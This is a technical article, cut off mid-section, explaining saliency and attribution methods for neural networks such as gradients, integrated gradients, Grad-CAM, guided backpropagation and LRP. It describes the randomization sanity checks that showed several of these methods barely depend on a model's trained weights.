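# Published saliency and explanation methods that failed sanity checks

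## Saliency maps, probes and faithfulness

Neural networks are hard to interpret because their learned numbers have no meaning that a person could look up, and an image classifier may use millions of them to label a photograph "gazelle". Since 2013 researchers have published many methods for explaining what these networks do. Saliency maps, also known as attribution maps, score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. The results of both are hard to check, even though they are easy to look at. Several well-known saliency methods were later found to produce nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

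### Networks, gradients and backpropagation

A layered network passes its input through a series of simple steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the general form as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1 x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$ and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Most layers in image networks are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters over every position of the image. Pooling layers in between often keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The top layer gives one score per class.

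The usual choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is inactive for an input when its output is zero.

The gradient of a class score $S_c$ with respect to the input is a list of numbers, one for each input value, that give the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the output back to the input. At every layer it takes the signal $g_l$ that arrives from above, sets it to zero wherever the ReLU was inactive, and multiplies the rest by the transposed weights:

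$$g_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l\, g_l$$

Here $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Training uses the same procedure to compute how each weight affects the network's error, then adjusts the weights a little at a time. Most of the explanation methods described below either use this backward step unchanged or replace it with another rule.

### What the two kinds of explanation are meant to show

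A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input a model relied on for a particular output. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each word. It did well on further images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was sorting people by gender. The training images were skewed: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The skewed counts alone would have justified this change, so the better score is weak evidence that the maps were right. Still, people intend to use saliency maps this way,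 to find faults in a model that they would not otherwise have looked for.

To probe a language model for part of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through it, saves the activations for each word at one layer, and trains a small classifier to label each saved vector as noun, verb, adjective and so on. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the layer carries information about part of speech. But the classifier may have learned some of the task itself, so its accuracy may not be due only to information in the layer.

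### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as a visualization's ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned, and they expect more faithful visualizations to be harder to read. They point out that a completely faithful explanation could be the full description of the model, which nobody could take in.

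A saliency map can look plausible without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model or training data. The images looked strikingly alike. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network answered "bird" will tend to accept the outline as the reason for the answer, even though an edge detector could produce a similar outline from the photograph alone.

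A saliency map can also be faithful but look implausible. Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled with bright pixels that seem randomly scattered. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) say that such a map may be faithful, because those pixels might really be central to the network's decision. If so, removing the speckle makes the map more plausible but less faithful.

### Why no ground truth exists

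Such doubts cannot be settled by comparing a saliency map with the correct one, because no correct map exists, and more labelled data would not provide one.

Part of the difficulty is that a saliency method must score every input value to explain a single output number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and Wang and colleagues note that a system with that many unknowns and one known quantity has infinitely many solutions. Even the natural requirement that the scores add up to the output removes only one degree of freedom.

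"Importance" also has no agreed definition. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which is simple enough to understand completely. Suppose $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input at every point along the way and so determines the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order, averages the results, and gives each input half the credit. Both answers are defensible, and no further fact about the function could decide between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually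 an ill-posed question, because every such method makes assumptions about what a missing feature means and what the input is compared with.

Indirect tests also have problems. One test is to blank out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls, but the score may fall only because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may properly use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors by the model, errors by the explanation method and artifacts of the altered data, so they stated axioms that any method should satisfy. The randomization tests of 2018 were more modest and relied on changes to the model that should change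 the map, whatever the correct map may be.

### Methods that use the true gradient

**The gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to find where in an image the evidence for a class lies without anyone having to draw boxes around objects. They started from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

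$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels $k$. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass.

Taking the absolute value of a gradient removes its sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values made clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the positive gradients were the informative ones. They also capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few very large gradients can leave the rest of a map almost black. These display choices affect how similar two maps appear.

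Gradient maps soon drew two complaints. One was the speckle. The other was saturation: a feature can matter a great deal overall and yet have no effect at the margin. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of a single ReLU,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and staying flat afterwards. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the gradient method assigns no attribution to $x$, even though it is the function's only input.

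**Gradient times input.** This method multiplies each gradient by the value of the input it belongs to:

$$x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The sign $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and as a considerable improvement on the plain gradient map. The product uses the sign and strength of the input as well as the slope. In a linear model, it is exactly the input's contribution to the score. Saturation is still a problem, because in the toy network the product is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

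Multiplying the gradient by the image also copies parts of the image into the map. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a sharp black-and-white edge in a photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even when the gradient has no edge there. If black pixels have the value zero, a black ball on a white background always gets a value of zero in the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, to the actual input $x$:

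$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The score of input $i$ is its distance from the baseline times its average gradient along the path from the baseline. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the total change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property the paper calls completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations approximates the integral.

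With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ equals the pixel's own value, so integrated gradients carry the structure of the image into the map, just as gradient times input does.

**SmoothGrad.** The target of Smilkov and colleagues was the speckle. They suspected that it came from derivatives that jump about over tiny distances, and they checked this by moving an image a very short way in a random direction. The start and end images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient of a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute a map each time and average:

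$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range worked best, and using more than about 50 samples changed the result little. The team chose these values by eye because, they said, there was no ground truth to support a better method. SmoothGrad can be applied to any other map $M_c$, and the average then uses the same backward rule as that map.

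**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues had another grievance. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the sharpest pixel-level methods of the time drew nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Grad-CAM gives up fine detail in exchange for a map that depends on the class. It follows the true gradient from the class score $y^c$ only as far down as the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of the activations of one filter. The method averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, then adds up the grids with those weights and keeps the positive part:

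$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU in this formula acts once, on the finished map, and does not alter the gradient during backpropagation. For the common networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the user enlarges to the size of the image and overlays as a heatmap.

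### Methods with a modified backward rule

The remaining methods send a score back through the network using a rule other than the ordinary gradient. The oldest of these methods differ from the gradient only in how they handle the ReLU.

**Deconvnet.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, were after something other than the reason for a classification. They wanted to see which pattern in an image had excited a given unit in the middle of a network. Their "deconvolutional network" sets all other activations in the layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. It undoes pooling with the help of "switches", which record where each maximum had been; it applies a ReLU to the signal; and it filters the result with the transposed filters. The steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. Leaving pooling aside, the rule is

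$$r_{l-1} = W_l^T\,[r_l]^+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Simonyan and colleagues showed that apart from the ReLU this is the same computation as the gradient.

**Guided backpropagation.** The switches became an obstacle for Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who had built a network with no pooling layers and so had no switches to record. In its higher layers the deconvnet no longer gave sharp, recognizable images. Their solution combines the two ReLU rules and lets a signal through only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal itself is positive:

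$$r_{l-1} = W_l^T\,[M_l\, r_l]^+$$

Four numerical cases show how the three rules differ at a single ReLU.

| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues state that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. They wanted a clean picture of the features behind a unit's activity, and they got one. But both methods can miss inputs that count against the output, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) observe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Guided backpropagation's maps were also more attractive than the deconvnet's but no more informative about the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues showed people maps of images with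 two kinds of object and asked which kind a map depicted, viewers chose correctly in 53% of cases with the deconvnet and 44% with guided backpropagation.

**Guided Grad-CAM.** To get a map with both fine detail and a dependence on the class, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map:

$$L^c_{\text{guided}} = \mathrm{upsample}(L^c) \odot r_0$$

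Here $r_0$ is the guided backpropagation signal at the input. It is computed with the modified rule and supplies all the fine detail, while the coarse factor comes from the true gradient.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output score as a quantity to be shared out. The score starts as the "relevance" of the output unit, and each unit hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to unit $j$ in the layer above, then

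$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by numbers near zero.

The rule looks nothing like a gradient, yet in the usual kind of network it amounts to one. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in the 2016 paper. If the sum in the denominator includes the bias, it equals the activation $a_j$ of an active unit. Over two successive layers the fractions multiply to

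$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}$$

and $a_j$ cancels. The same happens at every further layer. Since the relevance at the top equals the activation there, the last denominator cancels too, and what is left is $a_i$ times a product of weights, which is the activation times the gradient. For networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, plain LRP is therefore gradient times input and belongs with the true-gradient methods. It also follows that plain LRP does not cure saturation, even though Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the attempts to do so.

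**The z+ rule.** Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions differently. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the general form as

$$R^{(l)} = (\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-)\,R^{(l+1)}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ hold the positive and the negative shares. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ only the positive shares remain, and this is the z+ rule:

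$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_{i'} [a_{i'} w_{i'j}]^+}\, R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed +3 and −1, plain LRP assigns them relevance 3 and −1. The z+ rule assigns them 2 and 0, leaving out the negative contribution, because it is meant to show only the positive evidence for a prediction. Unlike plain LRP, this version does not reduce to the gradient.

**Deep Taylor decomposition.** Montavon and colleagues (2017) derived much the same rule in a different way. They treated a deep network as a stack of simple functions and used Taylor expansions to break each one down into contributions from its inputs. They reasoned that these contributions, combined across layers, should explain the whole network's output. For a layer that follows a ReLU, whose inputs are never negative, this gives the z+ formula above. Layers with other kinds of input, such as the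 first layer, have their own rules, and Sixt and colleagues note that these also guarantee non-negative scores.

Zhang and colleagues designed excitation backpropagation to highlight the regions that distinguish one class from another. It models top-down attention, in which a class at the top of a network selects the units below that support it. The selection is a probabilistic winner-take-all process, and the winning units pass the signal on. Its backward step is what Sixt and colleagues call the z+ rule. LRP with $\alpha = 1$, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation therefore use the same formula in most layers, despite their different justifications.

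**PatternAttribution.** Kindermans and colleagues (2018) worried that the weights themselves may point in the wrong direction. The input $h$ of a layer is a mixture of signal and noise, and a good weight vector has to cancel the noise, so it need not line up with the signal. Their method estimates the signal direction $p_i$ for each unit from the covariance of its inputs and then multiplies the weights by it:

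$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}{w_i^T\,\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}, \qquad r_{l-1} = (W_l \odot P_l)^T\, r_l$$

The rows of the matrix $P_l$ are the directions $p_i$ for that layer. The method rescales the weights according to how the signal varies in real data, then uses the rescaled weights in the backward pass. This rule allows negative scores.

**DeepLIFT.** Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT against saturation, like integrated gradients, but with a single backward pass. The user picks a reference input, for instance an all-black image for white digits, and the method records the activation of every unit on it. For each unit it then works with the difference $\Delta$ between the actual activation and the reference activation. The contributions $C$ of a unit's inputs $x_i$ have to add up to the unit's own difference:

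$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t, \qquad m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

The "multiplier" $m$ is a slope like the gradient, but taken over a finite step instead of an infinitely small one. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, under the paper's Rescale rule, it is $\Delta y / \Delta x$.

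In the toy network, suppose $x$ rises from a reference of 0 to 2. The quantity inside the ReLU changes by −2, from 1 to −1, and the ReLU's output changes by −1, from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is one half. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier from $x$ to the output is also one half, and the contribution of $x$ is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$. Integrated gradients gave the same answer. On $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Rescale rule assigns the whole contribution to one input. Its inventors considered this misleading, so they added a second rule, RevealCancel, that tracks positive and negative contributions separately.

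Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for finite steps, so two networks that compute the same function by different internal routes can get different DeepLIFT scores. Even so, DeepLIFT stays close to the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result by Ancona that the Rescale version equals gradient times input in ReLU networks with no biases and a reference of zero. DeepLIFT also keeps negative contributions, which the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the z+ rule discard. Among the modified rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, it was the only one whose maps still depended on the upper layers.

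### Kinds of publication

These methods were published with very different amounts of review. Authors can post a preprint online without a reviewer's approval. Conference workshops usually review papers lightly and often accept unfinished work. At a main conference, several reviewers assess each paper, the authors can normally reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision, all within a few months. Journal reviewers can send a paper back for revision several times, with no fixed end date. The same work often appears in more than one form. For example, guided backpropagation was a preprint in December 2014, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) cites it as a workshop paper at the 2015 International Conference on Learning Representations.

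## Randomizing the model and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues first reported a randomization test in a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that the saliency maps stayed much the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Adebayo and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, added more methods, further measures of similarity and a test with shuffled labels. This time some of the methods passed.

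Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its map unchanged. If an invariance conflicts with what a user needs the map for, the user can reject the method without knowing what the correct map looks like. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map meant for finding faults in the network should change when the weights do. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map cannot explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

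These checks can only count against a method. In slides for a later talk, Adebayo and colleagues noted that the checks detect invariance but do not show that a method is good.

### Replacing the weights

The model randomization test starts with a trained network, an image and the saliency map for that image. In the cascading version, the researcher randomizes the top layer's weights, then those of each layer below in turn, until no learned weights remain. After each step, the researcher computes the map again and compares it with the original.

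The cascade starts at the top because the top layers hold the most class-specific information. Randomizing the weights of the last layer alone makes the class scores meaningless. As Sixt and colleagues put it, a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the network's prediction faithfully.

The cascade randomizes layers cumulatively, so a change in the map at a lower layer may be partly due to the randomized layers above it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time, keeping all the others at their trained values, to measure how much a map depends on each layer separately.

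The team ran both versions of the test on photographs with Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, and the team randomized it block by block, in 17 steps. They also tested small convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next. Both types classified handwritten digits from MNIST and small grey pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST. Before randomization, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy on the MNIST test set and the perceptron 98.7%. The team drew the new weights from a narrow normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

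### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 and then displayed it in two ways. One display showed absolute values, so that only the strength of each score was visible, and the other used different colours for positive and negative scores. Scaling discards the overall size of the scores, so integrated gradients no longer add up to the change in output, but the team argued that a viewer could not see this property in a picture.

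They also used four numerical measures. Two of these are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps, and $n$ is the number of pixels, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. According to the workshop paper, the reason for this choice is that a map is useful mainly because it ranks the parts of an input.

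One version of the rank correlation ranks the pixels by their absolute scores and the other by their signed scores, and the two can differ sharply. Suppose a method gives four pixels the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1, and after randomization the scores are −4, −3, 2 and 1. The absolute scores have not changed, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the first pixel drops from the highest rank to the lowest, and the correlation is −0.2. A display of absolute values would show two identical pictures, although the first pixel now counts against the class and the fourth now counts for it.

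The third measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, was designed to compare images roughly as people see them. It slides a small window over two images $A$ and $B$ and computes at each position

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + c_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images.

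For the last measure, the researcher divides each map into cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within a cell. This produces a histogram of gradients, or HOG. These gradients describe edges in the map and are unrelated to backpropagation. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural photographs better than digits.

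The team compared real gradient maps for 50 images with random noise to learn what a low score looks like. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. A high score therefore means that two maps share something, but what they share may come from the photograph rather than the network.

### Results with random weights

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the model's weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed, however, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. This may be an artifact of SSIM, which gives a score near 1 to two flat windows of similar brightness. Large areas of a Grad-CAM map are flat because the method sets negative values to zero.

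With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the maps for a photograph of a junco after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps also remained similar to the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG, but the signed rank correlation went to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. According to the slides, the signs of the scores change while roughly the same regions stay marked.

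On Inception v3, the signed curves for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincided. By that measure, the methods that multiply by the input were as sensitive to the weights as the plain gradient, which passed. The case against them rests on the unsigned measures and on how the maps look to people. Researchers soon disagreed about how much the unsigned measures should count, but the practical risk is clear for anyone looking at a map of absolute values, because the map gives little sign that the network's weights have been randomized.

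Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither map changed at all in the cascade, on any architecture or data set, however many layers they had randomized. When they randomized one layer at a time, both maps stayed almost the same whichever layer they chose. Guided Grad-CAM takes all its fine detail from the guided backpropagation map, which helps explain why it failed even though Grad-CAM on its own passed.

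The workshop paper had been harsher on the gradient. There the rank correlations for gradients and integrated gradients fell at first and then held remarkably steady while the middle blocks of Inception v3 lost their weights. The team proposed a general explanation. They wrote a network as $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$, where $g$ is the lower part with weights $\gamma$ and $f$ is the upper part with weights $\theta$, and suggested that

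$$E(x) \propto h(g(x;\gamma))$$

In this formula, $E$ is the saliency map and $h$ stands for the details of the saliency method. The upper weights $\theta$ do not appear on the right-hand side, so changing them would not change the map. This does not hold for all the methods, since the gradient passed in the larger study.

### The correction for guided backpropagation

Adebayo and colleagues posted an erratum on the web page for their code, correcting the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant. The method is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. They still saw a strong resemblance between the input image and the map from a network whose weights were all random, and they think the paper's overall findings stand.

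The corrected result fits the formula from the workshop paper better than the original one did, since a map that depends on $g$ alone should change with the lower weights but not the upper ones. It also makes the failure more specific. Guided backpropagation carries some information about the filters in a network's lower layers, but none about the upper layers, which turn the features those filters detect into a decision.

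Later experiments support this narrower result. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) treated random weights as a bug that accidentally resets part of a model just before it is used. They repeated the cascade on VGG-16, an older and simpler image classifier, again trained on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution were insensitive to the upper layers. The 2018 study had not included the last two methods. Sixt and colleagues, who traced the cause to the modified backward rules, also found that guided backpropagation's map on VGG-16 stayed identical when they randomized the last layer. By contrast, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and all the methods that don't modify the gradient responded to randomization.

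### Training on shuffled labels

For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained the small networks from scratch on them. Shuffled labels leave nothing general to learn, but Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a network with enough weights can memorize them. Adebayo's team trained each network to more than 95% accuracy on its training images, though it could do no better than guess on new ones. They then computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

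The comparison with shuffled labels complements the one with random weights. A network with random weights does nothing useful, whereas a network trained normally on shuffled labels has memorized the label it was given for each training image. But the shuffled data contain no relation between digit shapes and digit names, so if a saliency method explains that relation, its maps for this network ought to differ from its maps for a network trained on the true labels.

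The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst judging by eye could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Guided backpropagation's map also changed visibly, as the erratum would suggest, since training on different labels alters the lower layers as well as the upper ones. But the new map still looked reasonable. For an image of a 0, it gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had no chance to learn what distinguishes a 0 from other digits. The map's plausibility is a failure of the method, but it is weaker evidence than the insensitivity to the upper layers.

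### How the input shows through

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the multiplication by pixel values in integrated gradients and gradient times input could by itself explain the lasting resemblance. Without using a network, they took an ImageNet image $x$, drew two lists of random numbers $u$ and $v$ in place of gradients, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The two products were similar even when the random numbers varied drastically. When gradients look like noise, as they often do, these methods may therefore return mostly the image.

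The mechanism is clearest on MNIST, where background pixels are exactly zero and so score zero whatever the gradient is. Only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, so maps from two unrelated networks will both separate the digit from the background, and their absolute rank correlation will be high. The signs of the scores on the digit still depend on the gradient, which explains why the signed correlation can fall sharply while the digit stays visible in the map.

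A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ separates the two ingredients completely. Its gradient is $w$ for every input, and SmoothGrad gives $w$ as well, because averaging a constant changes nothing. Integrated gradients with baseline $\bar{x}$ give

$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

(The paper prints half this value, but the error disappears once the map is scaled.) If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, so it easily passes the test, while the integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the image. In a linear model, each pixel does contribute its weight times its input value to the score, so the copy is not exactly wrong, but a viewer would be mistaken to read the object's outline as something the model has learned.

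### Edges without training

Other maps resemble drawings of edges for reasons besides multiplication by the input. In the comparison with an edge detector, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps by SSIM. These methods were also the least sensitive to randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the saliency maps. The new maps looked much like those of the full photograph, which suggests that the methods rely mostly on the edges.

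To see where the edges come from, the team analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

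$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an evenly lit region all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is either the sum of the whole filter or zero, and it does not vary from pixel to pixel. Near an edge only some of the nine are active, so the gradient is the sum of part of the filter and differs from the gradient in evenly lit regions.

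A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the brightness is 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and the filter has weights 2, −3 and 2. Where the brightness is even, the filter gives 1 or 5, both positive, so those units are active. At the last dark pixel it gives $2 - 3 + 10 = 9$. At the first bright pixel it gives $2 - 15 + 10 = -3$, so only this unit is inactive. The gradient is then $2 - 3 + 2 = 1$ everywhere except around the edge, where it is −1, 4 and −1. A map of the gradient is therefore uniform except for a sharp line at the edge.

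This filter was not trained, and many other weights would give a similar line. Weights that are all positive would not, because every unit would be active and the map would be flat. When the team computed gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated-gradients and guided backpropagation maps for a random filter of this kind, the results looked like the output of an edge detector. The team suggests that a similar principle may hold for stacks of convolutional layers, but did not prove it.

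Other work had already shown that the architecture of a convolutional network imposes a good deal of structure on an image, even without training. The workshop paper cites Alain and Bengio, who trained a simple classifier on the features of a small convolutional network with random weights. The classifier misclassified only 2% of the MNIST test digits. Ulyanov and colleagues used randomly initialized networks to remove noise from a picture and to fill in missing parts, with no training data beyond that one picture.

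Adebayo and colleagues concede that a map that depends only on the model's architecture may still be informative about that architecture. They would limit such a method to tasks where that information is enough, and they suggest treating some saliency methods as image processing, similar to edge detection or denoising.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended both tests to networks that find the objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They scored the maps from fully randomized detectors, using 15 images and six visual criteria, such as whether the map acted as an edge detector or still highlighted only the object in question. The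 highest possible score, 7, indicated the greatest sensitivity to the weights.

EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with every saliency method. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, whose maps had a checkerboard pattern that persisted when the weights were random. The team concluded that sensitivity depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

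Padmanabhan and colleagues' own explanation for the guided backpropagation result on EfficientDet-D0 weakens that conclusion. This detector has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method behaves like the ordinary gradient and its good score is the gradient's score. Their verdicts are also inconsistent. They state in their results that all the methods pass the model randomization test, but in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 yields explanations that pass both tests. For the label test, they trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and noisy boxes, and none of the four methods failed.

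## Why some saliency methods ignore the upper layers

Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule both discard negative signals during the backward pass, and their maps hardly depend on the upper layers, though for different reasons. Guided backpropagation nearly reconstructs the input image, while the z+ rule mixes its scores so thoroughly that the map no longer depends on where they started.

### Guided backpropagation in a two-unit network

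Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one class score:

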